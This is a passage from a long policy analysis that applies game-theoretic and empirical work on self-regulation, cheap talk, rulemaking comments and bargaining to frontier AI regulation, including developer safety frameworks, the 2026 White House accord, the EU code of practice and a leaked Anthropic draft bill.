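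These results fit the model, but they also fit several others. Predicting membership from education works only if education affects pollution through membership alone, and a highly educated state may also have newer plants. The reports began in 1987, so there is no earlier period to compare with. Conservation-minded residents are also customers, employees and neighbours, any of whom might press a company to pollute less even if no law were expected. Maxwell and colleagues cite a finding by Konar and Cohen that the companies whose share prices fell most when the figures were published went on to cut their emissions more than their peers. They read this as a sign of regulatory threat, but shareholders worried about reputation would produce the same pattern.

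The dates also make the cuts harder to interpret. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require standards for a long list of air pollutants, including most of the 17 chemicals. Some of the later cuts may have been early compliance with rules that companies thought inevitable, rather than pre-emption, which means cutting releases to prevent the rules. The study measured releases but not whether the cuts kept any law from passing, which is the part of the theory that matters most to a regulator.

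### Why a developer might wait

In the three-stage game, companies get one chance to act first, but real developers and legislatures can act at any time. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) study a continuous-time game in which companies can restrain themselves and a regulator can step in at any moment, and activists can start or stop a boycott. They find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay.

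A simplified example with invented numbers and no activists shows why the delay occurs. Each month without a certain safety measure does 2 units of harm to the public and saves developers 1 unit. Imposing the measure by law costs the regulator 20 units, and it costs developers 10 units more than adopting the measure voluntarily.

If developers were sure to act soon, the regulator would wait and save the 20 units it would lose by legislating. But developers who know the regulator is waiting have no reason to act. If the regulator were sure to legislate this month, developers would act first, and the regulator would have done better to wait. In equilibrium, therefore, neither side is predictable, and each has about a 10% chance of moving in any month. At that rate, the regulator's chance of saving 20 units by waiting a month offsets the 2 units of harm, and the developers' risk of losing 10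 more units by waiting offsets the 1 unit they save.

On average, someone acts after about five months, and half the time it is the developers. The regulator's expected loss is 10 in harm during the delay plus 10 in administrative cost, the same 20 it would have lost by legislating on the first day. The harm during the delay cancels out the savings from self-regulation. Developers do as well as if they had adopted the measure at once, and 10 better than under an immediate law.

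Egorov and Harstad find that activist campaigns aimed directly at companies help activists and hurt companies when there is no active regulator, because companies then restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott. When a regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to pre-empt it, and these campaigns hurt activists and help companies. A likely reason is that a regulator who sees a boycott under way may hope it will change the company's behavior, and so take longer to act. If this carries over to AI, a campaign that presses developers for pledges could delay a law that the campaigners would have preferred, provided such a law was coming.

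Egorov and Harstad say their predictions fit a pattern of more self-regulation and activism in the United States and more public regulation in Europe. Frontier AI has roughly followed this pattern, apart from the three state laws.

### When restraint invites stricter demands

Everyone in the three-stage game knows what restraint costs a company. Officials writing AI rules mostly don't, but they can infer something about the cost from a company's voluntary action. Lyon and Maxwell (2016) argue in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* that this can make companies reluctant to act, because a company that restrains itself reveals that restraint costs it little, and a regulator free to adjust its demands may then ask for more.

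Suppose a regulator would require r = 80 if it thought safety was cheap and r = 50 if it thought safety was expensive, and that it assumes safety is expensive unless it sees evidence otherwise. A developer for which each point costs half a unit pays 25 if it waits for the rule. If it builds in 44 points early, which a high-cost developer would never do, the regulator learns that its costs are low and requires 80, so the developer pays 40. Acting early raises the developer's total cost by 15, so it does better to wait and let the regulator assume its costs are high.

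The regulator could avoid this by promising not to use what it learns, but it would later want to break that promise. The same commitment problem makes developers doubt a strict rule. Whether voluntary action leads to a weaker or stricter rule depends largely on how much officials knew beforehand. Early action can only reduce what is left for a law to do if officials already know the costs, but otherwise it also gives them evidence of how much they could have required.

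The history of safety frameworks partly fits the second possibility. Once several companies had published frameworks, it was hard to claim that writing one was impractical, and California made them a legal requirement. But a law modelled on what a company already does requires little change from that company and may burden its rivals more. Maxwell and colleagues rule out the motive of burdening rivals by assuming that all companies are alike. In practice, frontier developers differ, and one with an established framework could welcome a law that requires everybody to have one.

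### Whether promises weaken support for a law

All of this assumes that voluntary action makes people less eager for regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this assumption on its own in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using survey experiments with environmental activists, ordinary voters and government officials.

The survey questions appear in Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018). One asked whether the government should require all new cars to reach 60 miles per gallon by 2020. Respondents then learned that car companies would voluntarily reach 50 (a "deep" commitment) or 40 (a "shallow" one), and answered again. Either all companies or only half took part, depending on the version. Questions on five other issues, including plastic packaging and bluefin tuna, followed the same design.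 Respondents rated their support on a scale from 0 to 100.

One sample of activists was 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and the other was 1,722 people who had signed a climate petition. The table shows the change in their support for regulation as a range across the three issues each person considered.

| Voluntary commitment | Audubon sample | Petition signers |
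|---|---|---|
| All companies, deep | −20 to −21 | −17 to −19 |
| All companies, shallow | −13 to −16 | −10 to −13 |
| Half the companies, deep | −2 to −3 | −1 |
| Half the companies, shallow | −1 to −3 | about 0 |

A weak promise by a whole industry thus reduced support several times as much as a strong promise by half of it. These respondents had already joined, donated or signed, so one might have expected them to be the hardest to placate. Modest commitments also reduced support among the 1,708 members of the public and among officials (923 respondents in 2015 and 608 in 2016).

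Malhotra (2019) describes simulations of how such shifts could affect a political contest. The side that wanted regulation dominated in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, in 16% when the whole industry made a shallow commitment, and in 4% when the commitment was deep. He concludes that greenwashing, meaning environmental claims with little substance, may work if an entire industry takes part.

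The order of the questions affected the answers. Among Audubon respondents, a pledge by half the industry lowered support by 3 to 6 points when they heard about it first, but had no effect when they heard about the industry-wide pledge first. A partial pledge may therefore have slightly more effect in practice, where it often comes before there is a complete one to compare it with.

Several features of the design probably exaggerate the effect. The researchers told respondents that companies would keep their word, and no opponent was there to point out that they might not. Survey answers are also easier to change than legislative votes. Fewer than one in ten of the invited officials took part, and more than three quarters of those who did held local posts. Voluntary action might also sometimes increase support for a law, by persuading people that the problem is real and that companies can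 afford to deal with it. An AI version of the experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could ask people about mandatory outside audits of frontier models, then tell some of them that every large developer has already agreed to an auditor and others that half have.

### Frameworks, pledges and the White House accord

The three-stage game depends on restraint that companies can't easily reverse. If a company can drop its restraint as soon as the threat of a law has passed, the law's supporters have no reason to be satisfied with that restraint. Safety frameworks only partly meet this condition, because a company can rewrite its own framework.

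Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February 2026. The earlier version included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In the terms of the worked example, the pledge was part of v, and probably the most expensive part.

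The pre-emption model offers two explanations for the change. Federal legislation may have looked unlikely early in 2026 (a high F), leaving little need for voluntary effort. Or the extra cost of acting alone, set at 10 in the example, may have grown as competitors caught up. The condition about competitors supports the second explanation. But a company motivated only by concern about AI might make the same change if it believed that pausing alone would make nobody safer. The revision is therefore weak evidence of why Anthropic made the pledge, but better evidence of how firmly such pledges bind. A legislator deciding whether a framework makes a law unnecessary should give the framework less weight for that reason.

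In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to frontier laboratories, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea, according to Asianet Newsable. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and that Altman promised to match it. Either company could later withdraw the access, but that would be harder to do quietly than rewriting a document, because the evaluators would notice and might say so.

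Embedded evaluators also learn how much safety work costs and how much of it a company has left undone. A developer worried about the mechanism in Lyon and Maxwell's paper would keep evaluators out or restrict what they could tell officials. The terms of access will therefore be better evidence of the company's motive than its announcement was. If evaluators may publish without the company's approval and report to regulators, the company has accepted a risk it would have little reason to take if it only wanted to pre-empt regulation.

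OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were also holding talks on coordinating their safety work, according to Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the companies needed no antitrust waiver for this. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had proposed a narrow exemption so that AI companies could share information about dangers such as loss of control and biological threats. By Maxwell and colleagues' reasoning, that exemption would leave the main obstacle in place. The five developers in the example already have information about threats, but each needs assurance that the others will build their 44. That requires an agreement on conduct, and the proposal as Bloomberg described it covers only information sharing.

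The White House accord of 29 September 2026 came closer to an industry-wide promise. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, although NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

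Maxwell and colleagues note that European governments have often signed "voluntary" agreements with industry too, but with a clear threat of regulation if companies fell short. Trump had shown little wish to regulate, and a president can veto a bill, so a binding federal law was hard to get. This matches the table row where F is 60 and a voluntary effort of 4 is enough. The model predicts roughly such a light accord here, but one would also expect it if the companies wanted much more and this was all the president would sign.

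Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the public may care more about how many companies sign an agreement than about its content. People can easily mistake six of the best-known American AI companies for the whole industry, even though Chinese developers and many smaller ones didn't sign. If AI resembles the environmental issues in the surveys, the accord could lower support for a law by more than its terms justify. But voters who learn that the companies see a need for outside auditors may instead ask why the auditors should be optional.

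In the same weeks, Lehane said that OpenAI supported the federal framework from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. This suggests that avoiding binding rules was not the company's only aim, although a developer with that sole aim might still support the framework if it expected some law to pass anyway and preferred this one to the alternatives.

### What would separate the motives

A developer can publish a framework or admit an auditor out of sincere concern, concern for its reputation, fear of lawsuits, or a wish to pre-empt regulation. All four motives may be present in one company, since the people who run the safety tests and the people who brief senators may have different reasons.

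Executives' statements can't show which motive a developer has, but the motives predict different responses to change. A developer that wants to pre-empt a law should do more when a bill gains ground and less when it dies. One that is sincerely worried should respond to what its tests show about a model, whatever is happening in the legislature. A serious incident doesn't help tell the motives apart, because it both shows that the danger is real and makes a law easier to pass. Better evidence comes from political events that reveal nothing about the technology, such as a court ruling on state powers or the midterm elections of November 2026. If voluntary effort shifts soon after one of these, with no new evidence of danger, pre-emption becomes a more likely explanation.

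The top row of the worked example gives the sharpest test of a developer's motive. Once a law is nearly certain, a developer that made voluntary efforts only to prevent it should stop or wait. A developer acting out of concern or for its reputation wouldn't be expected to cut back then. Early preparation for the new law could hide the drop, so researchers would have to look at safety measures the law doesn't cover. If a company let those measures lapse just as the bill became unstoppable, the lapse would be hard to explain except as the end of an attempt to prevent the law.

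A company that mainly wants a good reputation with customers and recruits, or wants to impress legislators, can be expected to favour measures it can announce. A company concerned about the danger itself would also fund work that outsiders never hear about. Budgets would show the difference, as would the amount of computing power each company gives to unpublished safety research. Outsiders rarely see either, but evaluators embedded in the company could.

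Developers may also act early to limit their liability, and this motive would show in their behaviour. Maxwell and colleagues mention that courts often treat polluters more leniently if they had their own auditing programme, and an AI developer may hope for the same. Such a developer would put its effort into keeping records and matching common industry practice, and would respond more to court decisions and insurance terms than to bills. It would also be careful about what it promised, because in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose public promises mislead its customers. This gives pledges some of the binding force that the three-stage game requires, but it also gives lawyers a reason to make them vaguer, since a vague pledge avoids the legal risk that a precise one creates.

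A developer's motive matters little to regulators when the work has lasting effects, such as filtering training data. When the company can stop a measure at any time, such as allowing an evaluator in, the motive determines how long the measure is likely to last. A legislature that gives up a bill in exchange for promises of such measures could keep the draft ready and publish a list of practices, saying that it will revive the bill if developers stop them. That would lower F for a later attempt, and developers would have to account for the lower F for as long as the list stood.

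## Drafts, comments and what developers know that regulators do not

A legislature that keeps a bill ready still has to decide how strict to make it. The developers the bill would bind often have the best information, because they have run the tests and paid for the safeguards. Officials can ask them, but developers have a reason to slant their answers.

### What a biased expert can credibly say

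*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert who advises a decision-maker but wants a slightly different decision. The advice is "cheap talk", meaning that it takes no money or effort to give, nobody can check it, and it binds nobody. A developer telling officials how much safety is feasible is in much the same position as this expert, though the paper does not discuss regulation.

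In this example, strictness runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100. The right strictness depends on facts that only the developer knows, and the regulator starts out thinking every value equally likely. The regulator wants to set the right value, while the developer wants a value 0.1 lower. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the rule's strictness and the value that side wants.

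A regulator can't rely on developers to report exact values. If it believed every number, a developer that knew the right value was 0.6 would report 0.5. If the regulator foresaw this and added 0.1 back, the developer would report 0.4, and so on until the regulator could learn nothing from the reports.

A vaguer report can work, such as one in which the developer says only whether the right value is below or above 0.7. The regulator then picks the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". If the right value is exactly 0.7, the developer wants 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both rules, so it doesn't care which message it sends. If the right value is 0.65, the developer wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, so it truthfully says "below". If the right value is 0.75, it wants 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, so it truthfully says "above". A lie would move the rule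 by 0.5, which is too far for a developer that wants to move it by only 0.1.

The same reasoning gives the cut-off for any bias b. At the cut-off a, the value the developer wants, a − b, must lie halfway between the two rules, a/2 and (1 + a)/2, so a = 0.5 + 2b. With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.7. With b = 0.25, it reaches 1, so every value falls below it and the regulator learns nothing from the message. Three credible messages are possible only if b is below about 0.083.

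The table shows the regulator's average squared error when it relies on the developer's messages and when it lets the developer set the rule.

| Developer's bias | Most messages that stay credible | Error when the regulator decides after listening | Error when the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.0004 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
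| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a decision-maker who knows an expert's bias is small often does better to delegate the decision to the expert than to ask for advice and decide alone. If a regulator delegates to a developer, the developer uses everything it knows, and the regulator's only loss comes from the developer's bias. California's SB 53 does a little of this by leaving much of the content of safety frameworks to developers. But the argument depends on the bias being small. In this model, a developer that would always prefer no rule can't credibly tell the regulator anything, and officials would be unwise to let it choose.

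Developers also lose when officials can't believe them. With a bias of 0.1, the developer's average loss is 0.041 under the two-message arrangement, but would be 0.01 if the regulator always learned the truth. A developer may therefore want outside evaluators in its offices simply because they make its claims believable.

Evidence that officials can check differs from cheap talk, and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows why hiding it can fail. The developer with the best test results publishes them, officials assume that everyone silent did worse, the next best then publishes too, and so on. But this works only if officials know that the results exist. If a company might never have run a test, officials can't infer bad results from its silence, which is one reason for a law to require particular tests as well as honest reports.

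### Who comments on a draft

When an agency publishes a draft, it is asking for information it lacks, and it can partly predict who will reply. Libgober (2018) models this in *What Biased Rulemaking Looks Like*. According to *Formalizing the Theory*, an appendix to a dissertation by Judge-Lord, the agency in this model balances its own view of good policy against the wishes of outside groups, giving each group a fixed weight. It doesn't know exactly what each group wants, so it guesses. A group comments if correcting the guess is worth more to it than the cost of commenting.

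Suppose, with invented numbers on the 0 to 100 scale, that an agency thinks the right strictness is 80 and gives a developer's wishes a quarter of the weight. It guesses that the developer wants 60, so it drafts a rule of 75. Suppose also that commenting is as bad for the developer as a loss of 200. If the developer wants 40, a comment would lower the rule to 70 and reduce the developer's loss, again the square of the distance, from 1,225 to 900, so it comments. If the developer wants 55, a comment would reduce its loss by only about 48, so it doesn't comment.

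The agency can work this out while drafting. If it keeps its guess when nobody comments, it can expect comments from developers that want less than about 45 or more than about 92. Those comments will be more extreme than the views of the industry as a whole. The agency can also learn from silence, because a developer that says nothing probably finds the draft tolerable.

In this example every comment changes the rule, because a developer wouldn't pay to write one it knew would have no effect. Judge-Lord objects that real rules often stay the same after comments. He suggests that commenters may misjudge how much an agency cares about them, or may be trying to make it care more, for instance by showing that many voters or members of Congress agree. If the developer in the example wrongly believed that the agency gave it weight, it would spend 200 and the rule would stay at 80. Some groups also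 comment for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as pleasing their members or keeping the right to sue.

Data on US federal rules support the objection. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro examined 12 rules, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million, on which commenters had raised 708 separate issues. Agencies made changes on 42% of the issues. They accepted 54% of requests to clarify wording and 38% of requests to change the substance, but only 14% of comments with a legal basis. It made no difference whether several commenters raised the same issue. None of the rules concerned AI, and counting issues gives small and large concessions equal weight.

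Commenters might influence an agency through threats as well as information. Libgober and Rashin (2023), in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, read 300 comments on 30 rules from six US financial agencies and sorted their content into information and threats, such as warnings of a lawsuit or trouble in Congress. Eighty percent of the comments were purely informational. Threats were rare at all six agencies, and richer organisations made them no more often than poorer ones.

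"Informational" describes the type of content, not whether it was true or useful. A bank's estimate that a rule will cost it $2 billion counts as information, even though the bank may lose nothing by exaggerating. Libgober and Rashin also count statements of what a group wants. The study therefore shows that companies mostly try to persuade regulators with claims about consequences, so it matters more whether those claims are credible.

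Legal threats were rare and very few led to a lawsuit, but almost every lawsuit against these agencies came from an organisation that had threatened legal action in a comment. An agency therefore can't infer much from a threat, though it can be fairly sure that a commenter who makes none won't sue. Libgober and Rashin caution that courts and Congress may defer more to financial regulators than to others. A new AI office with no record in court might receive more threats.

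### Asking for more in order to concede

An agency that expects pressure to weaken its draft may propose a stricter rule than it wants. It can then relax the rule after the comments and appear responsive while still getting what it wanted. Shapiro raises this as one possible explanation of his findings, citing a 2007 paper in which he suggested that agencies may "over-propose". He also suggests that agencies may look for concessions that leave the core of a rule intact, which would fit their readiness to clarify wording.

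Developers who recognize the padding will take a draft of 85 to mean 70. They won't credit the agency for conceding, although judges, legislators or reporters who compare only the draft and the final rule may. Developers who take the draft literally may prepare needlessly for 85, and those who don't may discount the next draft even when the agency means it.

If over-proposing were common, agencies should accept requests to relax a rule much more often than requests to tighten it. In Shapiro's data, the gap is small. Agencies disagreed with 59% of requests for less stringent rules and 65% of requests for more stringent ones. This is weak evidence against widespread over-proposing, because an agency could make a few large concessions that it had planned from the start. A researcher would need internal drafts from before publication to detect these.

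### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act provides for a code of practice that spells out its duties for general-purpose models. Companies may sign the code and use it to show that they comply, or they may show compliance another way. In September 2024 the AI Office opened the drafting process with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, rights holders and campaigners. Independent experts led the work and published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They published the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline.

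The early drafts named large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models would have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider. Four risks remained compulsory in that draft and in the final text: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The final text also kept outside evaluation of these models, except when a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The copyright chapter dropped the third draft's commitment for companies to seek information about data sets they got from others rather than by crawling the web themselves.

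These changes mostly made the code lighter. The drafters may have over-proposed at first, learned from comments that some measures were impractical, or given way to pressure. They did face pressure. The US government objected to the code in spring 2025, and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had better access to the drafts than others did. The published drafts alone don't show which explanation is right.

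The drafters also had to predict who would sign. Suppose five developers would accept codes of strictness up to 40, 55, 60, 70 and 90 respectively, and the drafters want the largest total strictness across signatories. At 40, all five sign and the total is 200. At 55, four sign and the total is 220. At 60, three sign and the total falls to 180. The drafters would therefore do best to choose 55, even though one developer would refuse to sign. This example leaves out the Act itself, which binds companies whether they sign or not.

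The Commission's list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta had refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and criticised the rest. No major Chinese developer was on that first list. A signature didn't necessarily mean approval, since Mistral had joined other European companies a month earlier in asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act. A company may sign because it expects officials to examine non-signatories more closely, and the Commission had indicated that it would ask them for more information.

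A developer that refused to sign the code had a year to choose its own way of complying before the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. But it also had to explain that choice to officials without pointing to a text they had already approved. If the Office's questions turn out to be equally demanding for signatories and non-signatories, companies will have less reason to sign the next code.

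### When developers don't know the risk either

In the cheap-talk model, the developer knows the right answer and slants what it tells the regulator. But perhaps nobody knows how a new model will affect society. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, studies this case. The developer and regulator are both uncertain and honestly disagree about how likely harm is, with the developer at least as optimistic as the regulator. The regulator can't observe what the developer believes.

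Suppose an AI product is worth 10 to each of 1,000 users, and the developer can charge them that much. If the product is harmful, it also costs society 40 per user. The regulator thinks there is an even chance of this, so it expects harm of 20 per user, more than the product is worth. The developer thinks the chance is one in ten. If the law makes the developer pay for all the harm, it expects to pay only 4 per user, so it releases the product to everyone.

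In the model, liability works when the regulator and the developer hold the same beliefs, but not when the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. The regulator could add a charge to correct for that optimism, which in the example would be 16 per user for this developer and zero for one that shared the regulator's view. But a developer that knows about the charge will claim to be worried to avoid it. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that taxes based on reported beliefs fail for this reason, and that a single tax for all developers generally can't produce the best amount of testing.

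Their solution has two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow full release or only a trial with a limited number of users. After seeing the results, it either approves wide release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

A larger trial provides more information but exposes more people to possible harm. Suppose a trial with m users has probability √(m/625) of settling whether the product is harmful, and always settles it with 625 users or more. The regulator estimates that each first-stage user adds an average loss to society of 10. If the trial settles the question, there is an even chance that the product is harmless and wide release is worth 10,000, so the information is worth 5,000.

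| Users in the first stage | Chance of settling the question | Expected cost of the first stage | Expected gain in the second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 28% | 500 | 1,414 | 914 |
| 100 | 40% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 57% | 2,000 | 2,828 | 828 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10,000 | 5,000 | −5,000 |

The regulator therefore allows 100 users. It doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because any developer at least as optimistic as the regulator wants to sell to 100 or more. A tax's effect depends on the developer's beliefs about how attractive each sale is, while a limit has the same effect on every developer that would otherwise exceed it. The developer also benefits from an informative trial, since the regulator won't approve wide release without good results.

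The mechanism also avoids the commitment problem that weakens a strict rule announced in advance. Guerreiro and colleagues let the regulator choose again in the second stage, when it would want to approve a product that now looks safe or withdraw one that looks dangerous anyway.

This result depends heavily on several assumptions. The regulator has to be able to reverse a release, which it can't do once a developer has published an AI model's weights. If release is irreversible, a trial has no value in the theoretical model, and the regulator either allows or forbids the product at the start. Both sides also have to see the trial's results, but a real developer may control the data or choose easy test users. Success is measured by the regulator's own beliefs, so a policy can count as optimal even when the agency is wrong about the danger. An AI model might also cause harm when the company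 uses it internally before any trial begins.

Developers sometimes choose limited release. Guerreiro and colleagues mention Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, which gave selected users access to Claude Mythos before any wider release. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, however, developers left to themselves either run larger trials than the regulator would allow or skip trials, and only a regulator that can refuse wide release corrects this. A dispute over how easily officials should be able to refuse began in October 2026, when an Anthropic draft on that question leaked.

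### Developers that ask for binding rules

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). To halt a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that no other federal agency could stop a model on its own.

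Under the draft bill, outside evaluators would check developers and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. The developer could choose and pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The draft would also preempt state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Hashim considers it weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, though better on company security and on models that break containment.

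Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, reads this draft more or less as self-protection. He also quotes a more favourable view from Bullock, that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit shutdown powers if they didn't trust the executive branch to use them fairly. Anthropic had recently faced such powers. A June order based on export controls made it withdraw its newest models, and officials lifted the order within weeks after informal negotiations, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*.

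Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put only part of what the company wanted into legal language, and that its thresholds came from California law. He promised narrower wording on federal preemption and said that some members of Congress would not pass a bill without preemption. Mowshowitz quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Because the draft was written to win votes, it is better evidence of what Anthropic was willing to trade away, including state safety laws, than of what the company would choose freely.

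On 30 November, Dario Amodei published a more demanding list in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks Congress for risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on the speed at which AI improves itself, and a way to pace development across the industry. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors. The government could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards lagged behind its abilities. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules.

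Such requests had already drawn public suspicion. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that AI companies seemed to be "asking for barriers to entry", and that this sounded like "moat digging", NDTV Profit reported. A moat is anything that protects an established company from challengers. Ferguson was talking about antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety, a month before the bill leaked, so he wasn't judging the bill or the letter, but his suspicion can still apply to them.

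Suppose a rule costs every developer 20 a year. A challenger that earns 15 a year leaves the market. If it had been taking 30 a year from an established company, that company pays 20, gains 30 and comes out 10 ahead. With an exemption for small companies, the challenger stays and the established company just loses 20. A developer that asks for the exemption is therefore harder to accuse of supporting the rule to shut out competitors. California's and New York's laws come close to such an exemption, because their heaviest duties fall on the largest developers. They could still burden a well-funded newcomer that reaches the frontier late.

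#### How much a request reveals

Officials can learn more about a developer's sincerity from the terms of its request than from the fact that it made one. A request is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that sincere developers are more likely to make it than self-serving ones. Suppose officials think the two types are equally likely, and that nine in ten sincere developers would ask for a binding law, but so would six in ten self-serving ones. A request for a binding law then raises the chance that the developer is sincere from 50% to 60%. If half of sincere developers but only one in ten self-serving ones would ask for a particular clause, a request for that clause raises the chance from 50% to 83%.

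Continued liability is probably the strongest evidence in Amodei's letter that Anthropic isn't only seeking its own advantage, since a company that wanted protection would be expected to ask that compliance shield it from lawsuits. Accepting stricter state laws is also a burden, because Anthropic would face more rules and couldn't predict them. Other terms are weaker evidence. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, so requiring them everywhere would burden its rivals more. The letter also supports three bills to tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which would hold back Chinese competitors. Amodei may well believe that these controls make the world safer, but a company thinking only of its market share would support them too.

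The waiting period is consistent with both sincere and self-serving motives. Anthropic plans to try 14 days on its own, far less than the 60 to 90 it wants Congress to require. A sincere developer might do this because it would lose its lead by waiting alone, but not if every developer had to wait. A self-serving one might do it because a 14-day wait does it little harm and makes a good announcement.

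Anthropic also said it was postponing the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. The delay is a better signal than the letter because Anthropic gives something up whether or not Congress acts. Outsiders can't tell how much it gives up, since they don't know whether the company would have been ready to start in November.

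In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responding to Amodei's first essay on pacing in September, Karpf (2026) argued that Anthropic's commercial position matters even if Amodei's concern is genuine. In a shorter version, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing, which went ahead in November. This argument would be stronger if a sincere developer had a clear reason not to list. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, and more strongly the further ahead it is. Someone who believes this would want the company to raise money and grow. But the same belief gives a safety reason for nearly anything that helps Anthropic commercially, so the safety and commercial motives are hard to separate.

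The midterm elections fell between the October draft and the more demanding November letter, but their timing does not help separate the motives. Two weeks before the vote, Cimino had already promised to narrow the wording on federal preemption and to explore policies on the pace of development. Mowshowitz had also predicted in October that the House, and probably the Senate, would soon change hands. A company that looks ahead would therefore have adjusted before election day, as would a sincere one that had listened to its critics.

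Ferguson's suspicion also affects how far officials should believe a developer that warns of danger. In the cheap-talk example, everyone knew the developer wanted a rule 0.1 too lenient. If it instead wants a rule 0.1 too strict, to keep out challengers, the cut-off moves from 0.7 to 0.3, and a regulator that hears the higher message sets the rule at 0.65 instead of 0.85. So a warning from a company that would lose from regulation justifies a stricter rule than the same warning from one that would gain. Officials who can't tell which kind of company is warning them should discount the warning somewhat, even if it is true. They can avoid this by asking for test results that an outsider can repeat, or by asking developers that would lose from the proposed rule whether they see the same danger.

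## Bargaining when other rule-makers and elections are alternatives

A developer that asks Congress for a binding law usually wants something in return, most often one national rule in place of many state ones. Legislators who want strict rules can offer that national rule in exchange. Both sides can gain from a deal, but either can refuse it and accept whatever the states do. Bargaining theory describes how the alternative to a deal affects its terms, and when the two sides should settle.

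### How two sides split the gain

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash worked out which deal two rational people would agree on, without modelling how they haggle. He assumed the deal would meet four conditions. No other deal could make one side better off without making the other worse off, and two sides in identical positions get the same. Changing the units of a side's payoff doesn't change the deal, and neither does removing a possible deal they wouldn't have chosen anyway. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get if the talks failed (their outside options).

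Suppose, with invented numbers, that a federal AI law is worth 100 points of benefit in total. Without it, industry gets 20 and the legislators who want strict rules get 30, so a deal adds 50. The product of the two sides' gains is largest when they split that 50 evenly (25 × 25 = 625, against 30 × 20 = 600 if they split the full 100 evenly). Industry then ends up with 45 and the legislators with 55. A bigger share for the legislators could mean stricter duties, more enforcement or more freedom for the states.

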